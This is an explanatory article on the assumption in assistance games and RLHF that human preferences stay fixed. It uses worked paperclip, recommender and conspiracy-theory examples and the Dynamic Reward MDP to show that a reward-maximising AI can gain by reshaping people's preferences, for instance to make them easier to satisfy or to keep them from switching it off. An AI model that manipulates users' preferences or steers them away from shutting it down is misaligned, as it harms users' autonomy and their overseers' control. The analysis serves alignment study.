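# Human preferences that AI systems can change: a gap in assistance games and RLHF

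## What do assistance games and RLHF assume about what people want?

Assistance games and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to get a machine to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together, in which only the person knows what she wants and the machine earns its reward by giving it to her. In RLHF, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would judge better.

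Assistance games and RLHF both represent a person's preferences with a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome, and both assume that this function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption and describe it as convenient but unrealistic. It is a fair description of most people over a few minutes but a poor one over years, and an AI system that someone talks to every day may be among the things that change their preferences.

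### The Markov decision process

Both frameworks grow out of the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in AI for anything that has to make a series of choices. A robot vacuum cleaner will do as an example. An MDP of its working day has four parts:

- The *states* are the ways things can stand: where the robot is, which rooms are dirty, how much charge the battery has.
- The *actions* are what the robot can do, such as move, suck up dirt or return to its dock.
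- The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. One pass over a carpet might clean it nine times in ten.
- The *reward function* $R(s, a, s')$ gives a number to each step, say +1 for every patch of dirt that the robot picks up.

A rule for choosing an action in each state is a *policy*, written $\pi$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon $H$, the number of future steps that count:

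$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The states and actions in this sum have a time index, but $R$ does not. A fixed reward function can still favour a quiet robot at night and a thorough one in the morning, because the state can include the time of day. However, if the state leaves out the owner's mind, the function cannot represent an owner who comes to rate the same outcome differently in the same circumstances.

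In a game like chess, the rules determine the reward, but someone has to design the reward for a household robot, and it is easy to get wrong. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook gives the well-known example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, repeatedly.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

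Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that the trouble lies deeper than careless reward functions. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Outside the laboratory, he argues, people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective has reason to defend itself against anyone who tries to interfere. He proposes a different design, first set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, on three principles:

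1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to mean how desirable a person finds anything, "from pizza to paradise". He explains in a passage of his book, reprinted in Gardels's Noema Magazine article *Human-Compatible AI*, that he avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code that engineers would install. The machine would learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and it would treat its predictions as uncertain.

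The second principle matters only together with the third. Russell points out that if a machine could never learn more about the objective, it could pursue the average of all the objectives it considers possible, and it would be no different from a standard machine. If it might get more evidence, it has reason to watch and ask. Russell also reports a result that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences loses nothing by letting her switch it off.

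In all three principles, people's preferences already exist and the machine has to discover them. Near the end of the same essay, though, Russell lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems, along with the worry that a machine might gain by making people easier to satisfy.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put the idea into mathematics. "Assistance game" is the later name for their model. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these ingredients:

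- a set of world states $s$, and a set of actions for each player, $a^H$ and $a^R$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which now depends on what both players do;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, where each parameter $\theta$ picks out one complete reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

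The game begins with one random draw from $P_0$, which sets the first state and $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$, but the robot knows only how likely each value was before the draw. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. Each then sees the other's action, and the transition function produces the next state.

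The transition function takes a state and two actions and returns a new state $s$, but not a new $\theta$. The value of $\theta$ drawn at the start therefore stays fixed until the game ends, and neither player's actions can change it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\Theta$ as a set of "static reward parameters", which they contrast with the changing state of the world.

The shared reward avoids a flaw in the older idea of copying human goals. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot's reward is the person's reward, so it tries to help the person get coffee.

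In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple at $1-\theta$. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then moves alone and can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Before she acts, the robot's belief (its probability distribution over $\theta$) is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she makes two staples, which she would do whenever $\theta$ is below 1/3, the robot's belief narrows to the range from 0 to 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot acts alone, it does best to treat this average as the true value of $\theta$. At $\theta = 1/6$, ninety staples are worth $90 \times 5/6 = 75$ and the even mix is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

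Suppose she had come to value staples less in between, raising $\theta$ to 5/6. Her ninety staples would then be worth 15. The robot makes no error under the game's assumptions, which give this change in her preferences a probability of zero.

The human's actions in the game can change what the robot believes about $\theta$, but $\theta$ itself stays fixed whatever the robot does. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But she should make one of each, because making two staples would lead the robot to produce ninety staples, worth 45.9 to her, when the even mix is worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that people have reason to teach, even when they lose a little by doing so, and that a robot should expect them to.

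Keeping $\theta$ constant also makes the mathematics tractable. Cooperative problems in which two players hold different information are in general extremely hard to solve. In the assistance game, the human's only private information is the $\theta$ she saw at the start, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. Some optimal pair of policies then depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, and the robot doesn't need to store the rest of the history. Actions from the first day and the last day are evidence about the same $\theta$, so evidence accumulates and none of it goes out of date.

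### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The assistance game is mostly a tool for thinking, while RLHF is a procedure that engineers run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes its version of RLHF as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error, using the rewards that each attempt earns. It needs a reward function, and nobody knew how to write one for, say, a simulated robot doing a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips instead. The procedure has four parts, which run at the same time:

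1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, favouring pairs on which several trained copies of the reward estimate disagree. A person marks one clip as better, or marks the two as equal. If she cannot compare them, the pair drops out of the data.
3. A neural network, the *reward model*, adjusts its estimate $\hat{r}$ to fit all the comparisons collected so far.
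4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the reward that $\hat{r}$ predicts.

Step 3 needs a link between rewards and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians had used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into scores. If clip $A$ has total reward $r(A)$ and clip $B$ has $r(B)$, the probability that the person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

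where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives $A$ a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the $\hat{r}$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people slip now and then even when the better clip is obvious.

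The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

Five years later a team at OpenAI applied the procedure to the language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, which yields from 6 to 36 paired comparisons, and the team fitted a reward model to these with the Bradley-Terry formula. Last came reinforcement learning, which maximised

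$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ the model after the imitation stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and it keeps the policy from exploiting errors in $\hat{r}$ too freely. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, so no second turn ever arrived in which the first could have had an effect on anyone. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

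### One function behind every judgement

Christiano and colleagues say that a person's preferences are "generated by" a reward function $r$ if she prefers one clip to another whenever the first has a higher total reward under $r$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding assumption for language models, that there is a function $r^*$ such that, for every prompt $x$ and every pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability of preferring $y_1$ is $\sigma(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2))$. This assumption makes all the judgements follow from one function, whose only inputs are a prompt and an answer, so the probability cannot depend on who is judging or when.

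RLHF data are also collected as if preferences were fixed. Each record in the database of Christiano and colleagues holds two clips and a person's judgment between them, but no date. Their warning that the reward function "may be non-stationary" refers to the estimate $\hat{r}$, which changes as new comparisons come in, while the person's preferences are assumed to stay the same.

Christiano and colleagues compare their scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. The Bradley-Terry model assumes, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) puts it, that "a game is inherently stochastic while the ability of a player is fixed". But real chess players improve and decline, which is why chess federations keep revising their ratings.

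Fitting a reward model still returns an answer when the assumption is false. Suppose a labeler judges the same number of comparisons in January and June, and prefers blunt answers to gentle ones in 80% of them in January but 20% in June. The pooled data show an even split, so the best-fitting reward difference is zero. The formula treats her change of mind as noise, and the resulting reward model describes her as indifferent between bluntness and tact, although she had a clear preference in both months.

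Researchers have studied this failure mostly between people. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the single reward behind all comparisons a strong assumption, since different people want different things. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a score fitted to many people's comparisons depends on a hidden rule for weighing them against one another, so pooling the comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference". Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time and were not the people who had written the prompts, and that the trained model reflects what this particular group and the researchers instructing it said they preferred. A labeler whose preferences change over time poses the same statistical problem as two labelers who disagree, and also a further problem, because the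 system being trained may have helped cause the change.

This mattered little in the original experiments, because a contractor's idea of a good backflip is unlikely to change in an afternoon. The assumption that preferences stay fixed becomes doubtful when the person giving feedback also uses the system for months.

### Human feedback in 2026

Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides reinforcement learning for language models into training on human preferences, to make assistants helpful and safe, and training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Verifiable rewards are now the main rewards used to build reasoning models and agents. Assuming that preferences stay fixed does no harm in that kind of training, because whether code passes its tests doesn't depend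 on what anyone wants.

Essays, advice and conversation have no such check. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant kinds of supervision for them, preference comparisons and *rubrics*. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer down into explicit criteria. A language model can judge each criterion and combine the verdicts into a reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Because human labels are slow to gather at scale, developers also use AI systems to produce the comparisons that human labelers used to make. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a standard variant of RLHF. Both substitutes keep the assumption, because the rubric or the AI judge's instructions contain somebody's view of a good answer, and that view stays fixed until somebody rewrites it.

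Feedback from people is also still used. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated in July, lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training of its Gemini 3 Pro family. It adds that the company trains AI models on data from users of its products, including their chats with Gemini. The summary does not state whether users' reactions serve as rewards, but the training data now includes the behaviour of users as well as that of contractors who compare two clips and then leave.

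### Why hold preferences fixed?

If there is only one reward function, the question of which policy is best has a definite answer. But when two reward functions disagree, a policy can be excellent by one and terrible by the other, and someone has to make an ethical decision about which one counts. Carroll and colleagues found that they could not avoid this decision when they built the Dynamic Reward MDP, a model in which $\theta$ can change.

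Economists made the same simplification long before. Carroll and colleagues trace its most influential defence to George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that appeals to changing tastes had explained no significant behaviour and mostly hid failures of analysis. This could mean that tastes really are stable or, more modestly, that explanations with stable tastes are simpler and should be tried first. If someone buys less coffee this year, for example, an economist would check the price before concluding that she likes it less. Robert Strotz had used a related strategy in the 1950s for people who fail to save for retirement and regret it. He kept their underlying preferences constant and explained the inconsistency by how they discount the future.

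Assuming that tastes stay fixed is defensible as a method for studying markets, and Carroll and colleagues grant that extra complexity has drawbacks. Their objection is specific to AI. An economist who ignores a change in tastes ends up with a worse explanation, but an AI system optimised on the same assumption keeps acting on the person and may itself change what she wants.

### Preferences, beliefs and feedback

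"She changed her mind" can describe several different events. A woman might order dinner through an AI assistant and rate each meal out of five stars, giving fish two stars in March and five in June.

She may have come to like fish, which would be a *preference shift*, a change in how she ranks the outcomes themselves. Or she may like fish no more than before, but the assistant has wrongly told her that this particular fish will cure her back pain. In that case her *belief* about the facts has changed, and her choice of dinner with it, but she still cares about the same thing, being free of pain. Or only her *feedback* may have changed, because the assistant now asks for the rating just after complimenting her taste, and she taps five to be nice.

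A reward model fitted to her ratings cannot distinguish these cases, because the estimated reward for fish goes up in each. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning in general picks up beliefs, moods, hunger and habits along with preferences. If a method assumes that people's choices always reflect what they want, it may treat a weak chess player's mistakes as evidence of trying to lose. In an RLHF example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeler working under time pressure may reward a wrong answer because it sounds confident. She believes the answer is true and has no preference for false ones.

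Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in a person's reward function, and that turning down breakfast just after eating it probably shouldn't either. They also think that nobody can yet reliably separate such cases from changes in the reward function, so they use $\theta$ for a person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything in her that affects how she evaluates an outcome. This definition fits what current methods learn, but it is broader than preference in the ordinary sense, so a result about influence on $\theta$ may turn out to be about beliefs.

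The distinction affects what would count as a remedy. If the assistant has misled her about her back, telling her the truth will probably lower the rating again, but if she has simply come to enjoy fish, there is no error to correct. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence, because a rise in clicks or ratings is compatible with all three explanations. To show that preferences have shifted, an experiment has to measure people's beliefs as well as their choices, and ask them when they have no reason to please the assistant.

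## Why does uncertainty about the objective not remove the problem?

In an assistance game, a machine that is unsure what someone wants can score well by watching her and asking. But if the machine's actions can also change what she wants, it has a second way to score well, and being unsure does not close it off. The argument has four steps:

1. The person's reward function sets the machine's reward. When her preferences change, the machine's reward follows the new ones.
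2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, given what the machine can do.
3. The machine's actions can affect which preferences she has.
4. So the machine may score higher by moving her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy than by satisfying the ones she has.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses and argues that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One of the four is that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible. But a system can make preferences and outcomes match by changing either the outcomes or the preferences.

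None of the four steps depends on what the machine knows. Mathematically, an unknown θ that can change is another hidden part of the state of the world, like the acidity of a garden's soil. A gardener who doesn't know how acidic the soil is can test it and choose plants that suit it. She can also add lime until the soil suits the plants she already has, and she hardly needs the test to do that.

### Paperclips and staples with a movable θ

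We can show this with the numbers from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example. The robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the person values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. For illustration, we also let the robot change $\theta$, which their paper does not do.

Suppose a person values the two items equally (θ = 0.5). Fifty of each are worth 50 to her and ninety of one kind are worth 45, so the highest reward the robot can get is 50. If it can first get her to care only about paperclips (θ = 1), ninety paperclips give it a reward of 90. Under her original preferences, those paperclips are worth 45, less than the 50 she could have had.

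The best reward available at each θ is

$$V(\theta) = \max\{90\theta,\; 50,\; 90(1-\theta)\},$$

which is flat at 50 between θ = 4/9 and θ = 5/9 and climbs to 90 at either end. Extreme preferences are the easy ones to satisfy here, so people in the middle are the most worth changing. Someone at θ = 1/6 already earns the robot 75, and it could gain only 15 by moving her to an extreme. All of this comes from the second step of the argument. If the robot could make ninety of both items at once, its best reward would be 90 at every θ and it would have no reason to move anyone.

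Now suppose the robot has no idea where θ lies, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The table compares four things it might do.

| What the robot does | Expected reward, by her preferences at the end | Expected reward, by her preferences at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its first belief (50 of each) | 50 | 50 |
| Watches her make two items, then acts | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Learns θ exactly, then acts | 67.8 | 67.8 |
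| Moves θ to 1, then makes 90 paperclips | 90 | 45 |

As expected in an assistance game, the robot gains from learning the person's preferences, but it gains more from changing them. This is an *influence incentive*, meaning that every policy that is optimal under the robot's objective changes her preferences. Uncertainty strengthens this incentive. A robot that knows θ gains 22 on average by moving it to 1, while a robot with only its initial belief gains 40, because it also no longer has to learn what θ was. Deference is limited in the same way, since an uncertain robot loses nothing by letting a person switch it off, but may gain by first changing her preferences so that she would leave it on.

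Persuasion usually requires the robot to give up some reward. Suppose it must give up 60, once, to move her from θ = 0.5 to θ = 1. In a one-round game, persuading her would leave it with 30, compared with 50 from the even mix. Over two rounds, it would earn 180 − 60 = 120 by persuading her and 100 by leaving her alone. Over $H$ rounds, persuasion gains the robot $40H$ before the one-time loss is subtracted, so it does better to persuade her whenever that loss is less than $40H$. A longer horizon therefore makes it worthwhile to give up more reward to persuade her.

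A longer horizon also matters when the robot can only nudge her preferences. Moving her from 0.5 to 0.55 gains nothing, because ninety paperclips are then worth 49.5 to her, which is still less than the even mix. A second nudge, to 0.6, makes them worth 54. The robot therefore has a reason to begin if it looks two steps ahead and nudges take little effort, but not if it looks only one step ahead.

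Comparing 90 with 50 is valid only if a unit of reward means as much at θ = 1 as at θ = 0.5. When θ is fixed and the robot knows it, the scale doesn't matter, because doubling all her rewards leaves the best action the same. When the robot can change θ, the scale affects whether doing so increases reward. If the designers measured reward as a percentage of the best the robot could do for her given θ, a robot that knew θ would score 100% at any value and gain nothing by changing it. A robot that was uncertain about θ would still gain by changing it, because it would then know θ.

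### Russell on the danger

Russell (2019) introduces the subject in *Human Compatible* with the same worry about AI systems making people easier to predict. His example is software that selects items for social media feeds to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell argues that the software does better by changing users' preferences until their clicks are easier to predict than by showing people what they already like. He also argues that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) draws the general lesson from this passage that a learning system is often not neutral towards the preferences it learns.

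Russell's confidence in the example varies. In the book he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he suggested controlled tests of whether recommender systems make people's views more extreme. The example is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it gives little indication of how large the effects are.

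Unlike feed-ranking software, which pursues clicks, Russell's design is supposed to pursue what people want, and this removes one problem. The book describes *wireheading*, in which an animal or machine short-circuits its own reward, like the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains until they collapsed. A machine whose reward consists of people's ratings could wirehead by forcing people to give it top marks. In an assistance game, the ratings are only evidence about the reward, so a machine that corrupts them only loses information.

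*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, mistakenly presents this as Russell's answer to the worry that a machine would control people's preferences, and calls it hard to follow. In the book, it answers only the problem of wireheading. It handles the case of a diner who gives five stars because her assistant has flattered her, since her rating is then bad evidence of her preferences. It does not help with someone who has come to care only about paperclips, because ninety paperclips really are worth 90 to her.

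Russell says an intelligent machine might deliberately change what people want to make their preferences easier to satisfy. He thinks a rule that machines must treat preferences as sacrosanct would be impossible to follow, because a useful robot changes people's experiences and therefore their preferences.

### Would people's objections stop it?

The most natural reply to the argument is that most people would object to a robot that changed their taste in stationery, and a machine that serves their preferences ought to count that objection too. Russell gives a reason for the objection. If Harriet, the human in his examples, prefers A to B, why would she undergo an experience that she knows will make her prefer B? She would end up choosing something she does not now want. The woman at θ = 0.5 doesn't need a special dislike of manipulation to object, because the paperclip plan is worse by her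 present preferences, 45 against 50.

The reply works if the robot evaluates the plan by her present preferences, but in the example it uses her later ones. Suppose she also dislikes being changed as much as losing 60 units of reward. If this counts against the robot once, at the moment of persuasion, it deters the robot in a one-round game but not in a two-round game, like the penalty of 60 above. If persuasion also makes her glad to have been changed, and only her later view counts, the robot loses nothing. If her original objection counts in every later round, the robot leaves her alone and gets 30 a round. But then the designers have given her earlier preferences authority over her later ones, which is itself a contestable choice.

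Russell's principles don't settle whether a machine has an incentive to change people's preferences. He writes that the principles accommodate changing preferences naturally, because they require machines to implement the current preferences of current humans. A machine could do this by judging each plan, including its distant effects, by what Harriet wants today. It would then score the paperclip plan at 45 and not carry it out. But a machine could also implement "current preferences" by adding up the reward Harriet will assign at each future moment, according to her preferences at that moment, and this would give it an incentive to change her preferences.

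The machine also needs evidence that a person objects to having her preferences changed. On Russell's third principle, evidence about preferences ultimately comes from behaviour, and someone who doesn't notice a gradual change won't protest against it. The machine could still infer from what people say and write that they generally dislike covert influence, so this gap in the evidence is smaller than it looks. But it would be relying on general knowledge about people, without any evidence from the person whose preferences are changing.

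### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell suggests, as "one possible solution", that machines should learn *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about the processes that may change their preferences, rather than about the result. He argues that if Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference. His examples of acceptable processes are travelling widely, joining a community that argues seriously about morals, and spending time alone in thought. He calls these *preference-neutral* because the person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. She expects to be better off afterwards, without knowing how her preferences will change.

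This seems about right for the office-supplies robot. It could bring her samples of both products and let her decide, but it could not campaign for paperclips.

This remedy is incomplete. Russell himself points out that a process can be neutral without being acceptable. Hitting yourself on the head is neutral in his sense, but few people expect it to improve their preferences. He also grants that some people will strongly disagree that his examples are neutral. A deeper problem is that meta-preferences are themselves preferences, so a machine that can change what people want may also be able to change which kinds of influence they welcome. And a machine that maximises reward will weigh violating a meta-preference against what it gains, just as it weighed the dislike worth 60, unless its designers prohibit the violation outright.

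Russell argues elsewhere in the same book that prohibitions are a poor defence. His *loophole principle* holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally cannot write rules that prevent it. He compares this to tax law, where the best solution is a taxpayer who wants to pay. By this reasoning, meta-preferences describe what a good system would respect but do not remove the incentive to get round them. Removing it would take something more, such as a learning process that the machine cannot influence.

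Russell has not claimed that uncertainty about the objective removes the problem, and his later essay leaves the incentive to change preferences as an open problem. He told 80,000 Hours that his three principles are not enough by themselves to guarantee safety, although he focused there on a different loophole, in which a machine alters its own program by acting on the outside world. He advised against training recommender systems by reinforcement learning, because the algorithm "will try to modify you". Supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded examples, might narrow people's interests, but he saw no sign that it deliberately shifts them.

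Russell does not want to ban all deliberate influence on human preferences. In *Human Compatible*, he tentatively considers social reforms that would make people more altruistic and less envious, perhaps with machines helping, and urges "extreme caution". In the last chapter, he argues that people may need to reshape their culture to keep machines from making them passive. A remedy that stopped machines from ever affecting preferences would also stop them from helping with such changes.

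### When people are still finding out what they like

Much everyday influence is welcome. Russell separates preference *change* from preference *update*, in which someone learns more about preferences she already has. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models assistance to a person who is still learning her own preferences.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and the player wants the highest total. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees only her suggestions. The average payouts stand for how much she enjoys each option, which never changes but which she has to discover. In the paper's example, someone tries out arrangements of her desk, and a robot might show her one that is better for her posture and that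 she would not have tried alone.

A robot can do harm if it assumes that a person already knows what she likes. Suppose she tries a standing desk once, on a bad day, and goes back to her chair. A robot that always follows her most frequent choice will keep choosing the chair. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck with the worse option permanently. They also prove that a different robot can avoid this, provided that she suggests the option that has done best so far more often than any other. This robot tries every option occasionally, at a diminishing rate, and otherwise chooses the one she has suggested most. The share of choices spent on worse options then shrinks towards zero.

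In simulations by Chan and colleagues, with four arms and 50 rounds, one artificial human usually picked the arm that looked best and otherwise picked at random. A robot with the right model of her learning added 2.13 to the total payout, while a robot that modeled her as already knowing her preferences reduced it by 3.95. Another artificial human stayed with an arm after a payout and switched after a miss. This strategy does poorly alone, but a robot with the right model of it increased the total payout by 3.75, because each of the human's suggestions revealed whether the last pull had paid out. Chan and colleagues list the use of such simple rules in place of real people as a limitation, and their robots often failed when they used the wrong rule to model the human.

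The robot's influence is harmless in this model because the payouts are fixed. The robot changes what she chooses, but it can gain only by bringing her choices closer to what she would have enjoyed all along. Outside the model, if she asks for the standing desk more often, the robot cannot tell whether she has discovered that she likes it or has got used to it.

### A robot that plans around human learning

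In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) allow a person's goals to change. The person steers a robot arm, and each movement is the average of her command and the robot's. She acts on an internal model, which may include how the arm responds, where she wants it to go or how she wants it to get there. A neural network learned to predict how this internal model would change from 50 demonstrations in each simulated task. The robot then planned with the person's internal model as part of the state of the world.

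Two of the tasks, both with simulated humans, concerned what the person wanted. In one, she wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one of them had room. In the other, she preferred to move the arm to a cup in a straight line, although grasps made that way tend to fail. The robot was rewarded for doing the task well, as measured by its own parameter, θ*, with as little intervention as possible, but not for changing her mind.

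The robot changed her mind anyway. It pushed harder at the start, and her goal or preferred path moved towards the robot's. It then had less to do and did better on the task overall. A comparison robot that assumed her preferences were fixed pushed too weakly to change them, and eventually stopped pushing and carried out her commands. So the influence came from planning with a model of how people change, without any instruction to influence her.

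It is unclear how far this result carries over to people, because Tian and colleagues programmed the simulated humans to learn from the arm's movements. The experiment therefore tests what a planner does when it can influence people, but not whether it can. They also assumed that the robot knows best, and they note that the person's underlying reward could be described as constant, with only her subgoals changing. The woman with the trays, for example, presumably wanted one with room from the start. But the method doesn't depend on the robot being right. The planner moves people towards whatever earns it the most reward, and with the reward from the paperclip example, that would be whichever extreme was easier to reach.

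The study with real people was about learning the arm's physics, not about preferences, and the robot's explicit goal was to teach. Ten participants used finger gestures to guide a real arm round four points on a table while software made it drift to one side. In the teaching condition, the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. Their commands came significantly closer to the best possible ones than when they learned alone. But they did not notice the improvement, and in the questionnaire they reported neither better control nor a better understanding of the arm.

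## How can changeable preferences be put into the mathematics?

In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ is hidden but never changes. In the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues, θ can change, and the analyst knows every value it can take and how the machine's actions affect it. Nobody knows this much about a real person. But with this knowledge assumed, ignorance of what people want can't be the reason if it is still unclear what the machine should do.

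### Adding θ to the transition

A DR-MDP has five parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$. The states $S$ and actions $A$ are those of an ordinary MDP, and $\Theta$ is a set of reward parameters, as in an assistance game. The other two parts are new:

- The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ returns the next state and the next θ together. Recommending a video can change someone's viewing history and also what she likes.
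- There is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Each of them gives a number to every event $(s, a, s')$, including events that happen while the person has a different θ.

A sober man's view on whether his friends should hand him his car keys when he is drunk, for example, may change once he is drunk. An ordinary MDP can assign only one reward to handing over the keys, while a DR-MDP keeps a separate reward for each view.

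For any single θ, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with $R_\theta$. If one policy is best for every θ the person could come to have, it hardly matters that her preferences change. For example, someone whose enjoyment of jazz doubles over a year wants jazz throughout. When no policy is best for every θ, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. The office-supplies example becomes ambiguous once the robot can change θ, because the person wants fifty of each item at θ = 0.5 and ninety paperclips at θ = 1.

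To say that a machine influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. The model uses the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the machine always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of θ under that policy. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

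An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it.

Under these definitions, a machine that keeps someone's tastes from changing, when they would otherwise have changed, influences her as much as one that gives her new tastes. The definitions also cover side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a machine only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to change the person, this objective has an influence incentive, although the machine gains nothing from the change. They chose this broad definition because earlier work had counted only cases where the machine gains by controlling θ, which could miss harmful side effects. An influence incentive therefore means that successful optimisation will change the person, whether or not the change is bad or anything in the machine aims at it.

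The baseline is the weakest part of this approach, because a news feed always has to show something and so has no obvious form of inaction. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different baseline would change which policies count as influence.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

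The central example has one state, two actions and two values of θ. Each day, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist ("influenced Bob"), and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self ("natural Bob"). Natural Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being shown more. Each Bob also uses his own numbers to rate days when he would be the other Bob, so natural Bob doesn't want to be shown the theories even on days when he would believe them.

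Over $H$ days, starting from natural Bob, the two constant policies score as follows.

| What the system does | Judged by natural Bob throughout | Judged by influenced Bob throughout | Judged each day by Bob as he is that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves him alone | $10H$ | $-100H$ | $10H$ |
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | $-100H$ | $100H$ | $100H - 200$ |

The first two columns of scores disagree completely, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. The last column shows *real-time reward*, one of eight candidate objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. It resembles what a recommender system maximises when it learns from clicks, since the user makes each click with the preferences she has at that moment.

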